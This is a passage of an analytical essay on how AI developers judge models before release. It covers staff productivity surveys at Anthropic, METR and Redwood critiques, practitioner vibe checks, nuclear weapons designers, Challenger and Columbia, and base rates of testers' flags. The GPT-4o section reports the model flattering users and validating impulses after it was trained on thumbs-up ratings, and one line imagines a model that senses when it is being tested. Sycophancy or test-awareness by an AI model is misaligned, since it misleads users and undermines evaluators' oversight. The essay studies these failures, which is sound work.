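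In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced the time on each task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considered the data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

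Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. The best method of checking self-reported gains had therefore stopped working while those gains were rising, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks for which AI helped most. METR thought the true effect was probably larger than its estimate.

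METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The answers were broadly consistent with each other, which shows that people took the questions seriously but doesn't rule out a shared overestimate. METR's own staff gave lower figures than other groups. The gap between speed and value is the more useful finding for interpreting the fourfold figure at Anthropic, because employees asked about "productivity" could report either.

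### Fourfold, then twelvefold

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. The figure was a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very high answers. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders could not tell what the figure meant or how seriously Anthropic took it. Redwood regards such surveys as one of the best ways to measure AI's effect on research, particularly for models that the public cannot use, but it thought Anthropic had done this one badly, or at least had not shown that it had done it well.

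"Four times as productive" could mean that the company gets as much done with AI as it would if its employees worked four times as fast without it, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration. It could also mean that AI is worth as much as hiring three more people for every current employee, which is less valuable because large teams have to coordinate. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The last meaning produces the most inflated figures. If AI makes experiments easier to run, a researcher may run 20 that were hardly worth running. Doing them by hand would have taken weeks, but without AI the researcher would have skipped most of them.

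Redwood's rough guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Redwood thought that well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Redwood also estimated the effect of a true fourfold acceleration in labour. In its model, the pace of AI research grows with labour speed raised to the power of 0.55, with the remaining weight on computing power for experiments. Employees working four times as fast would then make research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would require a labour acceleration of about 5.3 times in this model, whereas Anthropic had implied about 40. Redwood considers any exponent from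 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so the same fourfold gain could speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.1. At the upper end, the staff's answer would have put Anthropic past the doubling in its threshold, so the meaning of the question mattered for the safety decision.

Bottlenecks are another reason to distrust a simple average. If AI speeds up half of a researcher's week tenfold and leaves the other half unchanged, the same work takes 55% of the time it used to, an overall gain of only 1.8 times. People who have just received a new model may think mainly of the half that became faster. Bottlenecks also limit a company's overall gain when faster researchers have to queue for the same computers. In February 2026, when staff were reporting an average gain of about 2.5 times from Opus 4.6, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that the total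 speed-up from coding models was 15% to 20%. Both figures could be correct if Amodei meant the company's overall progress and the employees meant their own tasks.

Some output data suggest that the gains were larger than Redwood thought. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implied a serial gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone under every economic model considered. The calculation assumes that code is as good and concise as it used to be, which is doubtful when an AI writes it, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Still, a count of code does not depend on anyone's memory of working without AI.

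Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the exact question, how long people spent answering it, and the views of named leaders. It would also prefer a third party to run the survey. METR wanted a larger sample, but Redwood was most interested in employees who understood the different meanings of the question and had thought about them, even if they were unrepresentative. Redwood is probably right for a question this confusing, since adding people who each interpret "productivity" differently would only make the average harder to understand. But employees who like to forecast AI progress may also share assumptions about it, so a developer that follows Redwood's advice should publish those employees' reasons along with their numbers.

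Six months later, in October 2026, the self-reports were much higher. Anthropic employees answered informal Slack polls about how much the company's strongest internal model sped up their work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that their answers, given as emoji reactions, averaged about twelvefold. METR, which saw the results during its investigation that autumn, treated them as very loose evidence. Slack normally shows everyone the reactions already on a post, so late voters could see what their colleagues had chosen. A more formal survey published that month found smaller gains, even though it asked about tasks well suited to AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Anthropic's staff said such a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work.

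If the twelvefold figure were a true serial acceleration, Redwood's formula would imply that AI progress was almost three times as fast. METR estimated that progress that October was about twice as fast as before, and part of the increase came from causes other than AI. The formula is too rough to prove that the employees were exaggerating, but a reader who took the emoji votes at face value would probably have overestimated how fast Anthropic was progressing.

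## Interviews and field studies of how practitioners judge models

A staff survey collects employees' conclusions about a model, while an interviewer can also ask how they reached them, which outsiders need to know to check the judgment. Two studies from April 2026 looked at how people judge language models in practice, one through interviews and the other through a survey and public reviews. Neither covers the release of a frontier model. The closest well-studied comparison is with nuclear weapons designers, who lost their most important test in 1992.

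### How product teams check a model

For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who mostly build products on other companies' language models. The products included a system that turns clinical conversations into notes, voice controls for cars and a tool for analysing legal documents. The researchers held the interviews by video between February and May 2025 and labelled transcript passages by theme.

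Twelve of the 19 interviewees described starting with vibe checks, and one called them "irreplaceable". Only three could explain clearly what they did during one, while others spoke of a gut feeling. This difficulty is to be expected if the judgment is tacit, but an hour-long video call is a weak test of what people can explain. They might recall more of their reasons if they reviewed their sessions with the model.

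Some participants used vibe checks to find out what a formal test should cover. A data scientist working on law enforcement tools first prompts a new model by hand to learn what to look for, then generates many more responses with different models and settings and has users rate them. A developer of educational software builds a list of "quality markers" by asking what exactly was wrong whenever an output seems bad. A language model applies the list, but the developer makes the final decision. If testers work like this, the formal test will probably omit whatever they fail to notice at the start.

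The designer of a creative writing assistant had one of the most systematic methods. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and recorded a mark out of ten for each response in a spreadsheet, based on whether it sounded like the character as she imagined it. An outsider could not check those marks. Van der Maden and colleagues take this to show that structured evaluation ultimately relies on subjective judgment. One person is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and creative writing is a favourable case for it because nobody can look up how a character ought to sound. A doctor, by contrast, can say whether a clinical summary has reversed a diagnosis. METR's researchers were closer to the designer's position when they scored models' evaluation designs.

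Earlier studies also found that practitioners relied on impressions. Van der Maden and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues, working before the recent boom in language models, found that 71% of their mostly academic participants trusted manual inspection over automated methods. Nahar and colleagues found that only about 36% of teams at Microsoft had proper evaluation mechanisms. Both groups treated the reliance on manual checks as a problem. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that it may be a necessary adaptation to models whose outputs vary and often have no single right answer. They may be right, but the habit could also persist because nobody has had time to build anything better. Several participants in their study called their own methods unscientific and wanted to make them more systematic.

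The title refers to the difficulty of turning results into improvements, which 17 of the 19 participants had. A team can't tell from a poor score whether to change the prompt, the model or the search system that supplies the model with documents. One participant's story is more worrying for release decisions. She had asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 on "groundedness", a measure of whether the retrieved documents support its answers. At best, they said they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. She suspected they might ignore a result they disliked. Anthropic avoided this in its biology trial by stating in advance which ratings would worry it.

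Only six participants described documenting their evaluation methods for later use. An auditor would therefore find little written record of how most of these teams evaluate models, however good their judgment was.

The researchers relied on interviews. They did not watch anyone do a vibe check, and they did not compare the verdicts with how the products later performed. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons practitioners give and the words they use. Participants believe that vibe checks catch what metrics miss, but the interviews can't show whether they do. A few anecdotes suggest that developers' impressions can mislead them. One team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot until a young Black woman tried it and said it seemed patronising.

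### Turning a vibe check into a procedure

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how users vibe-check models and tried to automate the practice. They surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media, about half of them AI experts. Of all respondents, 82% had vibe-checked a model, and 86% had found that one felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. People who answer a post about testing models probably test them more than most, so the survey can't show how common the practice is, but it is more informative about method. Respondents mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared models side by side. In judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted into their work.

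The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used two language models to pick out each passage in which someone tried a model on a concrete task and gave an opinion, then checked the results by hand and grouped the recurring themes. (They had chosen the two models by vibe-checking them.)

In the resulting scheme, a vibe check has two parts. The first is what the person tests, which can vary in seven ways:

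- the type of task
- its complexity
- its real-world setting
- the role or audience that the prompt specifies
- how much the prompt leaves unsaid
- how tightly it constrains the answer
- whether it supplies reference material

The second is how the person judges the answers. The scheme has eleven headings for this, including correctness, clarity, tone, mental effort, reliability and whether the model resists what the user wants.

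The scheme separates two reasons why people disagree about a model. They may have given it different tasks, or they may have seen similar work and cared about different things. Their notes would need to record both the tasks and what they cared about for an outsider to tell which reason applies.

Itzhak and colleagues then automated the scheme for short programming problems. A language model turns a brief description of a user into a profile, which includes a weight from 1 to 5 for each of seven criteria. It then rewrites standard problems as that user might phrase them, and a further check tests whether the same solutions would still be correct. Two models answer each problem. If only one model's code passes the tests, that model wins. Otherwise, language models compare the answers on each criterion from the user's point of view, and the weighted comparisons determine the winner.

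Suppose model A is better on clarity, human-likeness, tone and mental effort, and model B is better on workflow, context and consistency with the user's role. In a simple weighted vote, A wins by 12 to 10 with the researchers' weights for a beginner, and B wins by 13 to 6 with their weights for an advanced developer.

In the experiments, rewriting the problems changed the judges' preferences more than giving every criterion equal weight, which had little effect. The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. Judges acting for a beginner preferred GPT-5.1 3% of the time on the original problems, 6% after neutral rewording, and 77% on the rewritten problems. For the advanced developer, rewriting lowered GPT-5.1's share from 91% to 58%. Two people who value the same qualities could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they phrased their requests differently.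 But the beginner's preference between two Qwen models stayed at 54% after rewriting.

The researchers never compared the procedure's verdicts with users' own preferences, so nobody knows how closely the two match. They wrote the four main profiles themselves. They built two others, one from a beginner's Reddit posts and one from a YouTube programming channel, but did not ask those people which answers they preferred.

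As a partial check, six graduate students judged 32 pairs of answers on behalf of a profile. They agreed with the language-model judges about 90% of the time on the original problems but only 50% of the time on the rewritten ones, where they agreed with each other just 40% of the time. The 90% figure is probably too high, because the researchers had already removed pairs on which the automated judges did not agree enough. The 50% figure comes from only eight pairs, and the students said they sometimes skimmed long answers. Itzhak and colleagues call the results for rewritten problems inconclusive, and since their main finding is about those problems, the human check does little to support it. The results also depended on the choice of judges. When the researchers excluded judges that were also competing, GPT-5.1's share for the advanced developer fell from 58% to 40%, which turned a win into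 a loss.

The automated version is far from a safety assessment, because it leaves out reliability and safety and uses small problems whose answers a computer can check. The scheme itself may be more useful to a developer. Employees could record what they asked Heron to do and what they looked for in the answers, and an auditor could repeat their requests. They would also need space for unexpected observations, because the scheme's headings come largely from reviews of chatbots and have no obvious place for a remark such as "it seems to know when we are testing it".

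### Nobody has reported a release decision from inside

No outside researcher appears to have published a first-hand observation of a frontier developer deciding whether to release a model. Outside researchers also seem not to have published an interview study of the people who make these decisions, or of the safety evaluators and red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) who advise them. A few participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study work on safety or governance, but for products. METR has interviewed Anthropic employees, but to assess the company's claims about AI progress.

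Interviews afterwards would help but could not fully replace an observer. A manager who decided early and found the reasons later may sincerely remember the reasons coming first. An observer could note when people first stated a view on Heron, whether anyone changed their mind, and how often the release date came up. Developers would worry about trade secrets, and people may behave differently when observed. Even so, Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, let an anthropologist work among its weapons scientists for six years.

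### What weapons designers could not write down

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. They had no security clearance, so they asked how designers worked and avoided the details of particular weapons. They published the results in 1995, and MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines*.

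By then designers relied heavily on simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but did not fully trust them. The physics was well established, but no computer could work out from first principles exactly how a particular bomb would behave, so every program contained approximations. The designers adjusted these approximations against real explosions, and thought a prediction pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. Even a correct prediction did not prove a program right, because several models could fit the same result and some might fail under other conditions.

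Experienced designers filled the gap with judgment. They had a feel for what would work, which parts of a program to trust, and how a weapon's age or the surrounding temperature would affect it. One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, and took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Interviewees' estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from fifty to seventy.

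The laboratories made some of these judgments through a formal procedure. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a component, it sent a report to the designers, who decided whether the flaw mattered. Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. An outsider could learn from a file of those decisions what the designers had accepted and rejected, even if the designers could not fully explain why.

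MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that readers should take some of the designers' testimony with "a pinch of salt". Some of it came from the laboratories' campaign against a test ban, and designers whose jobs were at risk had an obvious reason to say that nobody else could do them. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the designers' word. If written knowledge were enough, a country with good plans and the right materials should have been able to copy a bomb fairly easily. The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to reproduce an American design, and both ended up closer to reinventing it. This makes the designers' account more believable, but it shows only that their knowledge was hard to pass on, not that their judgments were right.

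The comparison with AI is imperfect. A weapons designer could spend a career on one kind of device, whereas researchers have only weeks with a new model before its release. But researchers get far more practice, because they can use the model all day, while a designer might wait a long time for a single explosion.

### After the explosions stopped

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an anthropologist who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987 described what happened after Congress halted American nuclear tests in 1992. In the 1980s, the laboratory had insisted that it could not be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, publicly disagreed and told Congress that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by using their judgment and having old ones rebuilt.

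The laboratories' position changed after a two-day meeting with the energy secretary in May 1993. The meeting was going badly for the laboratory directors when one of them offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the budget stayed the same. The government then paid for a giant laser, new experimental machines and some of the world's most powerful computers. Senior managers later told the anthropologist that the weapons' reliability ultimately depended on expert judgment. Kidder was unhappy with this too, because he had wanted exact copies of tested designs and the laboratories were letting the weapons change as they refurbished them.

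The new equipment gave designers evidence, so they may have had good reason to become more confident, but the director made the offer before the laboratories had built most of that equipment. An interviewer at much the same institution would have heard in 1988 that judgment was not enough without tests, and ten years later that it was.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought designers' tacit knowledge might fade as people with testing experience retired. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by the anthropologist who worked at Los Alamos, records the same fear among the scientists there, who joked that they were relics and dinosaurs. One senior engineer worried that younger colleagues might be unable to carry out a test if the government asked for one. By 2006 many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the weapons. The anthropologist thinks this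 was largely because the community still shared an identity and a belief in the importance of its work.

Confidence of that kind is weak evidence that the designers' judgment was still good. If their skill had declined, they would have had no sign of it as decisive as a failed explosion. A senior designer remarked in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a simulation program is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of having excellent judgment. Livermore's laser provided a partial check on the programs, and in 2012 the Department of Energy complained that its shots were producing less energy than the programs had predicted. When the anthropologist last visited, the designers still had great confidence in the weapons and gave their close agreement with each other as one reason.

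## Cases in which measurements overrode experts' unease

Nuclear weapons designers kept relying on their judgment after they lost their most important test, whereas OpenAI put test results ahead of expert judgment in April 2025. Its tests of a new model looked good, but some of its expert testers felt that something was wrong. OpenAI released the model anyway and had to withdraw it within days. The decisions that preceded the loss of two American space shuttles look similar, though both cases are more complicated than the usual story. People remember such cases because they ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often experts' unease is justified.

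### The update that felt slightly off

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company checks each new version of ChatGPT's model in four ways. Staff run it through sets of test questions, and experts do lengthy vibe checks. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mostly test for ways a malicious user could do harm. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one.

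OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful. It says that one, called HH by staff, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The only evidence against launching the update was what OpenAI called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched it anyway and completed the rollout on April 25.

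The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against the company's own published guidelines for the model. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The A/B test was not an independent check on this training, because it also measured whether users liked the model, and a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

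OpenAI concluded that the testers had been "picking up on a blind spot" in its measurements. But it also said that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Testers who described the model as "off" may have noticed the symptom without being able to name the fault, as one would expect of a tacit judgment, or they may have disliked the new style of a model that happened to have a serious fault as well.

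Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH had felt off to the team because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the channel before the launch decision but give no date. If that order is right, the testers had identified the fault before the decision, and OpenAI's account understated what they knew. An auditor with access to the channel could quickly check the order from the message dates.

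Without OpenAI's longer post, the public might never have heard about the testers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter statement from earlier that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention them. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the shorter statement as thin and welcomed the longer post. In a commentary with the same title as that post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) said he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

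Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was more sympathetic to the managers. They probably had hundreds of measurements, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. Lambert added that models often feel odd during development, and that testers can convince themselves that a model is good or bad. If so, testers must often report that a sound model feels off, which would give managers some reason to discount the next such report.

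### A promise that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add a sycophancy test to its launch process, and let some users try new versions early in an optional "alpha" phase.

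The promise to measure sycophancy is the easiest to confirm, because OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its GPT-5 system card that August. It has since added other checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes alignment tests and close monitoring of models that only its staff use.

It is much harder to tell whether testers' unease alone would now stop a launch. OpenAI appears never to have described such a case, and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave poor scores on alignment tests as the reason. OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because users would not notice if a tester's misgivings delayed an update by three weeks, and the company would have little reason to tell them. Outsiders could check only if OpenAI published at least the number of launches it had delayed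 or blocked because of testers' unease.

At about the time OpenAI promised to take faults such as sycophancy more seriously, it kept a milder form of sycophancy in ChatGPT to preserve gains it could measure. It described the version it restored in April as having "more balanced" behaviour. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among them. They report that OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

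### Cold seals that an engineer could not quantify

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch. The forecast for the morning was about 26°F (−3°C), and no shuttle had flown with seals colder than 53°F (12°C).

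Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the teleconference held the evening before the launch in testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident. He had examined the boosters from an earlier flight at 53°F and found grease between the seals "black just like coal", a sign that gas had got past the first ring. He feared that colder, harder rubber would seal too slowly. When NASA asked him to quantify this concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone objected that a flight at 75°F had also leaked. Boisjoly replied that it had left less soot, and lighter soot, a comparison he had made largely by eye.

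A NASA official, George Hardy, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and about half an hour later the company withdrew its objection. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a flight was safe, but that night its staff tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not.

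When an expert cannot quantify a concern, its influence depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Boisjoly's unease is enough to stop the launch if the people who want to launch must show that the seals work in the cold, but it counts for almost nothing if the engineers must show that the seals will fail. A developer could assign the burden of proof before anyone tests Heron, when nobody yet knows which side the rule will favour.

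The engineers' case was also stronger than it sounded. The Presidential Commission found that the managers had compared temperatures only among flights with seal damage, where temperature seemed to make no difference. Across all flights, seals were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature were irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The managers therefore had no sound measurement that contradicted Boisjoly, because their analysis left out most of the flights.

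Still, all 24 of those flights had returned safely, and the Presidential Commission made its comparison when it already knew which data to examine. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had also wanted a delay, but he told the Commission that "a lot of the data was inconclusive".

### Diane Vaughan's reading

In the popular version, managers under pressure to launch knowingly overruled their engineers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the popular version in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had broken no rules, and that they and the engineers had learned together, over several years, to regard damaged seals as acceptable. Each time a flight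 returned safely with some damage, they took it as evidence that such damage was tolerable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her reading, the managers applied a standard of proof on the evening before the launch that the engineers normally shared, and an argument based on the colour of soot did not meet it.

Much of the Commission's own evidence fits this reading. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and NASA had told headquarters it was safe to keep flying. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions. In December, McDonald himself asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. His colleague Brian Russell, who had drafted the case for closing it, said he had done so "because I was asked to do it".

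NASA's system listed the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch. The booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, later called this an error. The Commission also found that several inches of paperwork from the launch reviews did not mention the seals. An auditor reading those files that week would have found no sign of disagreement.

The figures NASA did have were less objective than they looked, because someone had to judge which ones to compare. Mulloy testified that the safety margin was wide, because a seal could lose 125 thousandths of an inch and still work, while the worst loss so far in the type of joint that failed on Challenger had been 53 thousandths. A questioner pointed out that earlier reviews had compared a predicted worst case of 90 thousandths with a limit of 95, a margin of about 5%.

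Vaughan probably plays down the testimony about pressure, which Boisjoly said he felt strongly. But her reading is more worrying for an AI developer, because on her account an honest manager who followed every rule could make the same mistake. The Commission's findings suggest that telling senior decision-makers about engineers' objections would be a partial safeguard. The most senior NASA officials never learned that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have approved it if they had known all the facts.

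### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

During the launch of the shuttle Columbia on January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. The damaged shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, again killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a process much like the one Vaughan had found. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but photographs showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with suitable images. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

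After another large loss of foam in October 2002, NASA's photo analysts recommended that managers classify it as an anomaly. That classification would have required NASA to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The managers declined and asked instead for an explanation of the cause, then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return.

Columbia's engineers wanted a measurement but did not get one. According to NASA's own case study (2013), nobody had ever seen such a large strike so late in a shuttle's ascent. Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts, therefore asked a shuttle manager to explore getting pictures of the wing from classified military equipment, but NASA never obtained them. The news report *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists eight missed opportunities during the flight, beginning with an unanswered e-mail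 in which the engineer Rodney Rocha asked whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing.

Without pictures, analysts relied partly on a computer model called Crater. It predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles, but the analysts discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage. The Board later found the model inadequate for the task, in findings that Spaceflight Now reprinted. The analysts had overridden an alarming number for reasons that seemed sensible, and their reassuring conclusion was wrong. Columbia therefore does not support a general rule that managers should trust experts over measurements. It does suggest that when experts are uneasy about something new, managers should let them look more closely.

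### GPT-2, where the worry looks excessive

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld the full version and published a much smaller one. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, two graduate students had published their own replica. More than a billion people now use AI, much of it far more capable than GPT-2, which looks harmless in comparison.

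OpenAI had no measurement to overrule when it decided how to release GPT-2, because nobody had a good test of how much harm a text generator would do. Its staff judged from samples of the model's writing and from what they thought people might do with it. They were right that people would use language models to produce spam and propaganda, but seem to have been wrong that GPT-2 was good enough to make much difference. In their defence, the delay in releasing it lasted only nine months and gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. It is unfair to call a precaution foolish only because nothing happened afterwards, just as it is unfair to call a launch reckless only because it failed.

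### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 10% of a company's updates are faulty, and that a tester flags 70% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 updates, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Of the 340 flagged updates, 70 are faulty, or about 21%. The tester is useful, since a flag doubles the probability of a fault and an unflagged update has only about a 5% chance of one. But a company that blocked every flagged update would hold back almost four sound ones for each faulty one. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if launching a faulty update does about four times as much harm as delaying a sound one. That is obviously true for a space shuttle and less clear for a change to a chatbot's personality, although the harm that sycophantic versions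 of ChatGPT may have done to vulnerable users suggests that it is often true there too.

People outside the company do not see these 340 flags. If they hear about all 70 that preceded a fault but only one in twenty of the 270 false alarms, the tester will seem to be right 84% of the time. This selection bias can mislead careful people. The Columbia investigators noticed that five of the seven known losses of foam from one part of the fuel tank had occurred on Columbia's flights, and they considered criticising NASA for missing the pattern. Then they realised that NASA had usable images of that part from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 47 of the other shuttles' 85. They concluded that uneven image coverage probably explained the pattern. It may not explain all of it, because even among flights with images, Columbia's rate was much higher (five in 26 against two in 47).

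Hindsight adds a further distortion when several people test the same model. Suppose five testers work independently, each with the error rates above. There is an 83% chance that at least one of them will flag a sound update, so after almost any failure, investigators can find someone who felt uneasy beforehand. If we know only that at least one tester raised a flag, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to just 12%. If at least three did, it rises to 36%. OpenAI reported that "some" testers thought GPT-4o felt off, but did not say how many did or how many had no complaint.

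The rates of 10%, 70% and 30% are invented, and nobody outside the developers can replace them with real ones. To measure the real rates, a company would need to log every tester's verdict on every update, including false alarms and updates that nobody flagged. Testers would have to write down before the launch what they thought was wrong. Otherwise a note that a model "feels off" could count as a correct prediction of any fault found later.

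Such a log would fill slowly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so if 10% of updates were faulty, the company would see one faulty update every two years. It could learn faster by also logging verdicts on the many candidates that its engineers build and discard. When the company blocks an update, it never finds out whether the tester was right. Giving flagged versions to a small group of willing users, as OpenAI proposed to do in its alpha phase, would partly solve this problem.

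## When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether model assessment qualifies

Heron's developer could eventually learn how often the testers are right by logging their verdicts, but it has only six weeks and no log yet. It can still ask whether its staff have had a real chance to become good at the judgment it wants from them. Psychologists have spent decades studying what gives people that chance, mostly in fields such as firefighting, medicine and hiring.

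### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman approached expert intuition from opposite sides. Klein worked in naturalistic decision making, a tradition of field research on what experts notice that novices miss. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied fire commanders, expecting them to choose between two plans, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a problem, and looked for another only if they couldn't fix it. They could do this because they had learned to recognize many patterns over more than a decade.

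Kahneman helped found the heuristics and biases tradition, whose researchers look for systematic errors in judgment. While serving in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew each one well enough to predict how they would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. He later called this the "illusion of validity".

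Kahneman and Klein reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that, after several years of joint work, they agreed on most of the issues that mattered. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse sees that a baby is ill much as anyone sees that a friend is tired. Such recognition requires an environment with cues that reliably go with what the expert is judging. The expert also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback.

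A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a commander can learn to sense the danger. A stock trader has less chance to learn such signs, because the price of a share already reflects any useful public information about it. People can learn from regular cues even when the cues don't make the outcome certain, as poker players do when they improve with practice despite losing many hands that they played well.

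An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same, and people become confident when their information fits together, even if they have little of it and much of it is repeated. An officer who hears the same story about Heron from five colleagues may therefore feel surer than the story justifies.

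### Livestock judges and personnel selectors

Researchers had long disagreed about how competent experts are. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) suggested that they disagreed because they had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked at people who work on stable problems, such as physicists.

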